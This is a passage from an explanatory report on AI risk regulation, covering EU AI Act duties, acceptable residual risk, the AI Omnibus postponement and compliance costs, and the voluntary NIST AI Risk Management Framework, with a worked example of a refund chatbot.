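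Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse evidence on how the system performs throughout its life. If the system no longer complies, the provider must correct, withdraw or recall it. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, who can impose fines for breaches of the Act. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, though a breach such as discrimination is much harder to notice than an injury.

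### What must the deployer do?

The exam board is a deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor the software and keep its logs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists these among the main duties of deployers. The board must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are suitable, which here means that the scans are readable. It must tell pupils that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their grades. If it has reason to think that the software poses a serious risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

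Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price their life or health insurance. The exam board must do an assessment if it is a public body. If it is private, it probably must as well, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* names education as an area of public service. A supermarket chain that uses AI to hire cashiers does not have to do one.

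The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out what the assessment must contain:

- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one the provider has made, but it must update the information when circumstances change. It can also build on the impact assessment that data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data.

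The rights assessment can reveal things the provider could not have known. For example, the exam board may know that one region's schools have few specialists to diagnose dyslexia, so many pupils with the condition are missing from the company's figures. But Article 27 does not require the board to show that the risk is acceptable. The board notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and does not need its approval before using the software.

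### How much risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not set a limit or specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority or court may disagree later.

The Commission's draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. While the EU was still negotiating the text, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that this requirement was unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution. They cited what had happened with medical devices.

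EU law on medical devices already required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and a later version ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk". The rule also encouraged companies to hide their reasoning, with one trade publication advising manufacturers who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

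Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, as in the law of negligence. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Driving at five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but no country sets that as its general speed limit. They suggested borrowing the British safety law test that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may then refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

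The final Article 9 is a compromise. It no longer contains the phrase "as far as possible", and it requires providers to identify only reasonably foreseeable risks and to adopt only "appropriate and targeted" measures. But the negotiators did not adopt the European Parliament's proposal that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Providers must still reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", which, read literally, does not allow them to take cost into account.

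Suppose a larger AI model would prevent another 400 wrong grades a year and cost €200,000 more to run, which is €500 for each wrong grade prevented. If each wrong grade does €300 of harm, whether the company must use the larger model depends on how one reads Article 9.

| Reading of Article 9 | Must the company use the larger model? |
|---|---|
| Reduce risk as far as technically feasible, whatever the cost | Yes |
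| Reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | Probably, because the cost is less than twice the benefit |
| Reduce risk while the benefit exceeds the cost | No |

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, favours the middle reading. It fits the text best, since it gives weight to the words "appropriate" and "technically feasible" and does not treat a pupil's loss and a company's expense as equal. The Act aims to support innovation as well as protect people, which is an argument for the purely economic reading. All three readings are hard to apply in practice because the €300 figure is invented and nobody has an agreed way to price a wrong grade.

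There is also disagreement about whether a system's benefits can justify a higher risk. Suppose examiners working without software under-grade 4 per cent of scripts. The software's overall rate of about 1.9 per cent would be a clear improvement, even though it harms 1,860 pupils a year. Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act generally leaves no room for weighing risk against usefulness. The EU's medical devices law explicitly provides for this, but Article 9 does not mention benefits. But "acceptable" is a broad word, and it would be odd to reject software that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A comparison with existing practice seems justified, provided the company also reports who bears the remaining errors, because an improvement on average could still leave pupils with dyslexia worse off.

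Even a clear test would leave open who should apply it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that AI companies have a commercial interest in deciding doubtful cases in favour of lower costs. They also would not leave the matter to the "state of the art", which in practice can mean whatever large technology companies do. They note that Google announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept, in order to keep up with OpenAI. They doubt that standards bodies, which industry insiders dominate, have the expertise or legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

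One proposed remedy was to involve the people affected and have regulators give detailed guidance. The European Parliament had proposed that providers consult experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but Article 9 as adopted does not require this. Harmonised standards, most of which are still in preparation, may provide procedures for reaching a judgement, but they are unlikely to contain a limit for each use. A single limit for all high-risk systems would make little sense because an error rate that is tolerable in a practice exam may be intolerable in a final one. Regulators could still publish limits for particular uses after hearing from pupils, teachers and examiners.

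Without such limits, providers also can't be sure how authorities will later judge their decisions. Because of hindsight bias, people who know that a harm has happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An authority that reviews the exam software after a scandal might conclude that the company should have foreseen the harm. The company's best defence would be a dated record of its limits, its tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

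### Can product safety law protect fundamental rights?

The debate about acceptable risk is partly about method, because the AI Act uses product safety law to protect fundamental rights. Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the Act combines these two legal traditions and could fail if it does not account for the structural differences between them.

Almada and Petit analyse the problem through three themes. The first is law's difficulty in keeping pace with technology. The second is the regulatory lens, or how a law frames what it regulates. On this theme, their earlier working paper, *The EU AI Act* (2022), found a mismatch between means and ends. The third is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to continue as they began. In the exam example, procedures designed for lifts and toys would shape decisions about discrimination in schools.

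The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act*, published by an association of constitutional lawyers, contrasts product rules with rights. Product rules set out in advance what a manufacturer must do, and have so far relied on quantities that are easy to measure. The content of a right, such as the right to non-discrimination, is worked out afterwards, through arguments about individual cases and their social context.

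With the exam software, the gap between the two groups is only 0.6 percentage points, but pupils with dyslexia are a third more likely than others to get a grade that is too low. Both descriptions are correct, and the company can choose the one that suits it. If one of these pupils went to court, the judge would look beyond both figures and might ask whether the pupil was at a disadvantage, whether the board had a good reason for its method, and whether it could have marked the essay differently. The CE mark would not settle these questions, and compliance with the AI Act does not make a use lawful under other legislation.

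Error rates do not capture some harms to rights. A pupil may object to a machine grading a personal essay, even if the grade is accurate. Small intrusions by many systems can also add up to a serious loss of privacy, but each provider assesses only its own product and may find the risk acceptable.

The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise the rules of the internal market. Marušić argues in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU* that this power has developed beyond removing barriers to trade, and that the EU now uses it to build a regulated market with public interests, especially fundamental rights, written into its rules. Market law can therefore protect rights, though this does not show that a conformity assessment is a good way to do it.

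Oxford Law Blogs take a more modest view, describing Article 9 as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". They recommend judging the Act as a set of administrative tools that coordinate 27 legal systems. On this view, critics are wrong to expect the provider's risk file to protect rights as a constitutional court would.

An advantage of the product safety approach is that a test before release can reveal discrimination that individual cases would miss, as the American patient-selection software illustrates. Testing works well for harms that show up as differences between groups, if the provider looks for the right groups. People still need complaints procedures and courts for harms that testing handles badly, such as those that depend on personal circumstances or on whether a machine should make the decision at all.

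Assessing risks to rights is also a less mature practice than assessing risks to health and safety. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that those who implement the Act must strongly emphasise learning as they go. Exam boards, for example, could share the results of appeals with providers and authorities, who could then check whether a 3 per cent limit was sensible.

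## Why did the EU postpone its high-risk rules?

The EU postponed its high-risk rules mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers need to apply the rules. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, moved their start to 2 December 2027. It also moved the start for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

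### Why the rules depend on standards

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that the AI Act's broad requirements leave out. For the exam-marking software, a standard could set out how to plan and record the tests that Article 9 requires. Without one, the company must work from the text of the Act and may collect evidence that an authority later finds inadequate.

Much also depends on how good the standards are. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that good standards could become a model for other countries, while bad ones could commit companies to endless, expensive compliance work.

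### How the standards fell behind

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the drafting committees started work while the law's wording was still under negotiation. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025, which would have left providers more than a year to adapt. In June 2025 the Commission amended the request to match the final text of the Act and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the European Parliament records that they also missed.

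In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the key standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, the high-risk rules would have started before the standards were ready. The Commission proposed the postponement about five weeks after the measures were adopted.

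The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it had been published. The Official Journal did not cite it until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so the presumption of compliance began on that date.

EN 18286 mainly helps providers comply with Article 17, which covers written procedures and responsibilities. The exam company can use it to organise its staff and documents, but not to decide whether the software's error rate is acceptable. The risk management standard, which would support Article 9, and all the other standards were still in development in October 2026.

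### From movable dates to fixed ones

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. It would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, such as guidelines. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), put the longest possible delay at 16 months.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over regulated products delayed them. They agreed on 7 May, as Glismann and Köver reported that day in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force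 on 27 July.

The final law sets fixed dates. For the listed uses, the rules start 16 months later than originally planned, which is the longest delay the Commission had proposed. This rules out an earlier start, but nobody has to wait for a Commission decision to learn the deadline.

Fixed dates do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it by early September 2027 for the presumption to be available on the day the rules start, and providers would have almost no time to use it before then. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of the law, tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but the rules will start whether or not it does.

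The table gives the main dates, which come from the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and from the European Parliament's timeline.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
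| 2 December 2026 | The added prohibition; marking of output from generators already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

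The postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply, because the high-risk rules generally do not cover systems that were on the market before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies to private employers after the rules start in December without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to sell the first copy before August 2026.

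It is hard to predict how many systems will benefit, because companies update most software often and a significant design change ends the exemption. But the rule gives providers a reason to delay redesigns, even those that would make their systems safer.

### What else did the AI Omnibus change?

Parliament and the Council accepted some of the Commission's proposals and weakened or replaced others.

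| Subject | The Commission's proposal | The final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Move the duty from companies to the Commission and member states | Companies must still support staff training, but need not guarantee a level of knowledge |
| Systems exempt under Article 6(3) | End registration in the EU database | Keep registration, with less information |
| Monitoring after sale | Drop the compulsory template for the provider's plan | Same, with guidance and a voluntary template due by 2 September 2027 |
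| Machinery | Issue guidelines on how the two laws fit together | Move AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation |
| Companies just above the limit for small and medium-sized enterprises | Extend some of the smaller firms' concessions to them | Same |

The companies in the last row, called small mid-caps, may now use a simplified form for their technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. A large company that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. Small and medium-sized companies may also use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act offered only to the smallest companies.

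Several changes deal with overlapping laws. The AI Omnibus lets the Commission limit requirements that a product law already covers, and it introduces a single application for assessment bodies seeking approval under both the AI Act and a product law. A system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining risk and quality management procedures.

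The AI Omnibus also added the ban on nudification apps, narrowed the definition of "safety component" and gave the AI Office wider powers. It did not shorten the list of high-risk uses or rewrite Article 9. It largely kept the requirements for documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy, and the duty of some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

### What will compliance cost?

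The best-known cost estimates come from a study that the think tank CEPS carried out in 2020, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, for the Commission's impact assessment. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains the method. The study estimated that a provider with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that compliance would raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to 17 per cent if the provider met none of the requirements already.

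The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, gave much larger totals, which reached the press. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also put the cost for a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS objected to both figures. It believed that Mueller had reached €31 billion by applying the 17 per cent to all investment in AI, whereas the study assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk. If those systems received 10 per cent of the investment, the same calculation would give about €3 billion, and less after subtracting the cost of work that companies already do. The €400,000 was probably the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance, which only a company starting from nothing would pay.

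According to Tech Monitor, Mueller replied that the numbers came from the Commission's own study. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left quality management systems out of the official impact assessment because they thought most AI companies already had them. Mueller answered that this would favour established companies over new ones. CEPS has the better case on the total cost to the economy, but Mueller has a point about individual companies, because a start-up is less likely to have such a system and has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

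*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a lower figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes it to the Commission, but does not identify a document. Mills applies the figure only to systems already covered by product safety and quality management rules, so it would leave out the largest item in the CEPS study.

All these estimates are forecasts, and the CEPS estimates cover a draft of the Act. Nobody can measure the cost of full compliance until the rules apply, and the final standards will affect that cost.

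The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no real policy options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider digital package simplistic and one-sided, and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

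### Was the delay justified?

Companies had a reasonable case for more time, because a provider that built its procedures in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them when the standards appeared. The Commission held several consultations in 2025, including a call for evidence that drew 513 responses, and reported broad support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs. Banks got the full 16-month delay for their credit-scoring systems. But Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considered the EU's wider programme of deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

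The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act too demanding but does not think a delay will help. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Raposo argues that the Act's main faults are in its design. The same standards must work for hospitals, police forces and schools, so one that suits a hospital may be almost useless to a school. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. In Raposo's view, the AI Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", and uncertainty favours companies that can afford lawyers.

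Raposo is right that the main requirements remain, and so does most of the work. The criticism is less convincing on the standards, which were missing partly because of timing, and one has appeared since. But more time will not make a general standard fit every sector, and providers may still need guidance for particular uses.

Civil society groups object that people will have to wait longer for protection. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for citizens' influence on EU policy, argues that a delay is not a solution and that the AI Omnibus may have made the rules more complicated. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. Without a record of the failure, the driver cannot show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can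 follow the AI Act's standards until the new machinery requirements apply, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot make up for missing legal guarantees.

The Commission argued that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements and the systems they covered would stay the same. This overlooks the people affected before the requirements apply. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring program in early 2027 can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection laws, but the provider has no duty under the AI Act to have tested the program first. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission estimated the savings to businesses but not harm of this kind.

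The missing standards are a better reason to start the rules later than to exempt more existing systems. The EU could have given providers the extra 16 months and still required every system first sold in that period to comply by a later date, as it does for systems intended for public authorities.

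## How does the voluntary US framework work?

The NIST framework describes what an organisation that manages AI risk well would have in place, and each organisation decides how to achieve this. It covers all sectors and all kinds of AI. Organisations can use it without registering, reporting to an authority or being inspected.

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency asked the public for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and planned a formal review by 2028. The White House has since ordered changes ahead of that review.

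### What makes an AI system trustworthy?

The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: the system does its intended job, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its output, and someone answers for the results
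- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached a result and what the result means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information and people's control over it
- fair, with harmful bias managed: those responsible have looked for harmful bias and dealt with it

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others, because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. Reducing bias does not guarantee fairness. A system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

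The characteristics can conflict. When data are scarce, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect fairness. NIST writes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. The organisation has to choose and be able to justify its choice.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The core of the framework has four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result the organisation should achieve. The table paraphrases three subcategories from each function.

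| Function | Purpose | Examples of subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set up policies, responsibilities and a culture of attention to risk | Keep an inventory of AI systems (1.6); make executives responsible for decisions about risk (2.3); plan for failures in high-risk systems from other companies (6.2) |
| Map | Understand the system, its setting and whom it could affect | Document the organisation's risk tolerance (1.5); define how people will oversee the system (3.5); estimate the likelihood and size of each impact (5.1) |
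| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Show that residual risk is within the tolerance (2.6); evaluate fairness and bias (2.11); let users and affected communities report problems and appeal (3.3) |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, and do it | Decide whether to go ahead (1.1); document residual risks to buyers and users (1.4); be able to switch the system off (2.4) |

Map, Measure and Manage roughly follow the ISO cycle and apply to particular systems, while Govern applies to the whole organisation. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then Map, but they may work in any order and repeat steps as they learn more. They may also use only some of the subcategories, since NIST does not intend the list as a checklist.

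By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision whether to build or use the system. Under Manage, it also considers alternatives that do not involve AI. These steps partly answer Kaminski's complaint that rules applied before release tend to assume the technology will be used, though the people deciding may be those who wanted the system.

### Who sets the limit?

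Each organisation sets the risk tolerance referred to in subcategory Measure 2.6. NIST advises organisations to follow any limits in existing laws, professional rules or industry guidelines. Where there are none, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance, but NIST does not specify what counts as reasonable.

Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework while using the same triage software, even if one tolerates a missed emergency in every 10,000 uses and the other only one in every 100,000. Under the AI Act, an authority can overrule the provider of a high-risk system, but NIST has no such power.

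The framework also does not forbid any use of AI. An American employer could apply all four functions to software that reads its office workers' emotions, which the EU prohibits. The closest thing to a ban is NIST's advice that when risks are unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophe is possible, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. The organisation decides when this advice applies.

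NIST says it does not set risk limits because acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the use. It also admits that a risk management framework may not yet be very useful where nobody has worked out how much risk to tolerate.

### The Playbook and profiles

The subcategories are goals, so NIST publishes an online Playbook with suggested actions for achieving them. NIST staff have described it as "a more detailed how-to". The Playbook is also voluntary, so organisations can take whichever suggestions suit them.

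A profile adapts the framework to a particular situation. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several kinds. A use-case profile covers one application, such as hiring. A current profile records how an organisation manages its risks now, and a target profile sets out what it wants to achieve. Comparing the two reveals the gaps. A cross-sectoral profile covers technology or activities common to many sectors, such as large language models or the purchase of software.

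NIST does not prescribe a format for profiles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology offers one in its *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, where writers define what successful risk management would look like and what the profile leaves out.

The best-known cross-sectoral profile covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote it for NIST under an order from President Biden, and NIST released it in July 2024. President Trump has since revoked the order, but NIST still offers the profile. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

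| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Easier access to knowledge or tools for making such weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats or advice on self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | The resources needed to train and run models |
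| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Discrimination, and output that becomes too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Large-scale misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the models themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented |
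| Value chain and component integration | Data or software from other companies that the user cannot properly check |

The profile lists these risks alphabetically, so their order does not indicate which are the most serious. A shop and a laboratory would have to set very different priorities.

### A chatbot that misstates the refund policy

Suppose an American online clothing shop wants a chatbot to answer 40,000 questions a month about refunds. It builds the chatbot on another company's language model. Customers may return full-price goods within 30 days and sale goods within 14, but in trials the chatbot sometimes gets the policy wrong. The generative AI profile calls this problem confabulation. The figures in this example are invented.

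Under Govern, the shop adds the chatbot to its inventory of AI systems and makes a senior executive responsible for it. The directors decide that no more than 0.5 per cent of refund answers may be wrong, or 200 a month. They also plan what staff will do if the supplier's model fails.

Under Map, the shop works out who could lose from a wrong answer. If the chatbot promises a refund that is not due, the shop will honour the promise and lose $60 on average. If it denies a refund that is due, the customer may give up and lose the $60 instead. The framework covers harm to individuals as well as organisations, so the shop records both kinds of error. If it counted only its own losses, it would overlook the wrongful denials or even see them as savings.

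Under Measure, staff test the chatbot on 2,000 realistic conversations and repeat the test after each change.

| Version | Refunds wrongly promised | Refunds wrongly denied | Error rate | Expected errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 24 | 36 | 3.0% | 1,200 |
| Looks up the current policy before answering | 6 | 8 | 0.7% | 280 |
| Also passes questions about sale goods to staff | 3 | 3 | 0.3% | 120 |

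The first version would wrongly deny about 720 refunds a month, worth $43,200 to customers. Looking up the policy removes most of the errors, but the error rate still exceeds the limit.

Under Manage, the shop can reduce the risk, transfer it (for instance, through a contract that makes the model's supplier pay for errors), avoid it by no longer letting the chatbot answer refund questions, or accept it. The shop chooses to reduce the risk further by passing questions about sale goods to staff. This costs $16,000 a month and prevents 160 errors, or $100 per error prevented.

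Since the average refund is only $60, the directors could instead have raised their limit to 1 per cent, released the second version and saved the $16,000. If they had documented their reasons, they could still have said they followed the framework. The AI Act would not set an error limit for this chatbot either, because answering refund questions is not on its high-risk list and brings only transparency duties.

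The shop keeps checking real conversations after release, because customers may ask things the testers did not think of. In January it shortens the return period for full-price goods, but nobody updates the chatbot's copy of the policy. For three days the chatbot gives customers the old period, in about 4,000 conversations. The shop switches off the refund answers, writes to the affected customers and records the incident. It then returns to Map, adds policy changes to its list of hazards, and has staff test the chatbot whenever the policy changes.

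### How is the framework changing?

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST has since put a notice on its online edition that a revision is in progress, but it does not appear to have released a draft by early December 2026. NIST updated its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), under the government's new name for the technology on 30 September 2026, and the page still links to the framework.

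The clearest target is Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's setting, could also change. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact but does not name climate change. Misinformation comes up more in the generative AI profile, which the order does not mention.

Measure 2.11, which advises evaluating fairness and bias, uses none of the disputed terms, so it could remain unchanged. An employer that dropped such tests would still have to obey anti-discrimination law.

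NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport. The profile will help operators choose risk management practices and tell suppliers what they need, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note NIST published on 7 April. In a power station or waterworks, an AI system may have to respond to the same input in the same way every time, or fail without causing danger. It may also have to work with old equipment spread over a wide area. Sheh and Stanley give the example of AI that optimises a process, loses performance gradually when conditions worsen, and alerts human supervisors.

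The note describes what the profile will cover but does not yet give operators detailed recommendations. In its announcement *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), ANSI, the body that coordinates American voluntary standards, invited operators and others to help write the profile. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks.

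Guidance on incidents is changing too. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on what to do when AI systems cause harm or come under attack. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes updating the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying who does what among developers, deployers and users. The clothing shop would need to know this if its chatbot began to make mistakes after the supplier changed the underlying model.

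### Who uses the framework, and does it help?

The framework has spread beyond the United States. By January 2025, NIST was offering Japanese and Arabic translations (NIST, 2025), and Japan's AI Safety Institute hosts the Japanese version, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2024), on its website. The US State Department has published a profile on AI and human rights for governments, companies and civil society.

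These examples show that governments find the framework useful as a reference, but not how many companies apply it, how many of the 72 subcategories a typical company uses, or whether that company's customers are any safer. Jackson, a consultant, thinks the framework is becoming the "de facto U.S. standard of care", meaning what others would expect of a careful organisation, but this is an impression and not a measure of use.

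NIST had no evidence of the framework's effect when it published version 1.0. It left evaluation to future work and encouraged organisations to check whether their own risk management had improved. It expected users to benefit in nine ways, including clearer documentation, better information sharing and greater capacity for testing. All nine are improvements in how organisations work rather than reductions in harm. Better procedures may well reduce harm, but this has to be tested.

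A convincing study would have to measure results outside the company's files. For the refund chatbot, researchers could compare how often it gave wrong answers before and after the shop adopted the framework, and look at similar shops that did not adopt it. Even then, careful companies may be more likely to adopt the framework, so a lower error rate could be due to their existing habits.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

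Critics of voluntary guidance worry that a company may follow it only on paper. The framework makes this fairly easy because a company can choose the subcategories that suit it, set a generous risk tolerance, and then document that its system is within the limit. Measure 1.3 recommends that people who did not build the system help assess it, but they can be colleagues from another department. It recommends consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk may decide it needs to consult fewer people.

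NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives, and that effective risk management needs commitment from senior staff. It also warns that organisations can game their measurements.

One argument for flexible guidance is that it can be produced faster. NIST published the generative AI profile about nine months after President Biden ordered it, while the first European standard for the AI Act took more than three years. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the European standard has legal effect and needed more careful drafting. Flexible guidance can also be slow. The White House ordered the current revision more than 16 months ago.

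A stronger argument is that the framework can fit very different organisations. A hospital can apply most of the subcategories to its triage software, while a small shop can start with an inventory, a test and a way to switch its chatbot off. If both had to do the same paperwork, the shop might give up or hire a consultant to fill in the forms, which would also be compliance only on paper. Because the framework does not depend on a list of uses, organisations can apply it to a new kind of AI without waiting for legislators to add it.

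But guidance that is easy to change can change for political as well as technical reasons. NIST developed the framework through public consultation, and the White House then ordered NIST to remove certain subjects from it. Organisations can keep using the 2023 text, but they cannot assume that official advice will cover the same risks under every president.

Flexible guidance probably works best when a company would itself suffer from the failure. The clothing shop has a good reason to stop its chatbot from promising refunds that are not due, and the framework can help. It has much less reason to spend money on stopping the chatbot from denying refunds that are due, unless customers complain, journalists notice or a court intervenes. Voluntary guidance is weakest against harms that save the company money while someone else bears the loss.

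Outside pressure can make voluntary guidance harder to ignore. NIST has separately drafted guidance that adds AI to its cybersecurity framework. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring says it thinks regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use that guidance as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. The same could happen with the AI framework, which some laws already refer to. A company that ignored NIST's advice might then have to explain its decision in court, even though the advice was voluntary.

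## Where does US law make AI risk management compulsory?

US law makes AI risk management compulsory for most federal agencies and for makers of medical devices. Banks have fewer fixed duties, but supervisors examine how they manage their models. For other private companies, the rules depend on the state. California requires risk assessments for some automated decisions, and Texas protects some companies that follow a recognised framework such as NIST's. Colorado went furthest with a 2024 act that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI, but the state repealed it before it took effect.

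### Federal agencies' own use of AI

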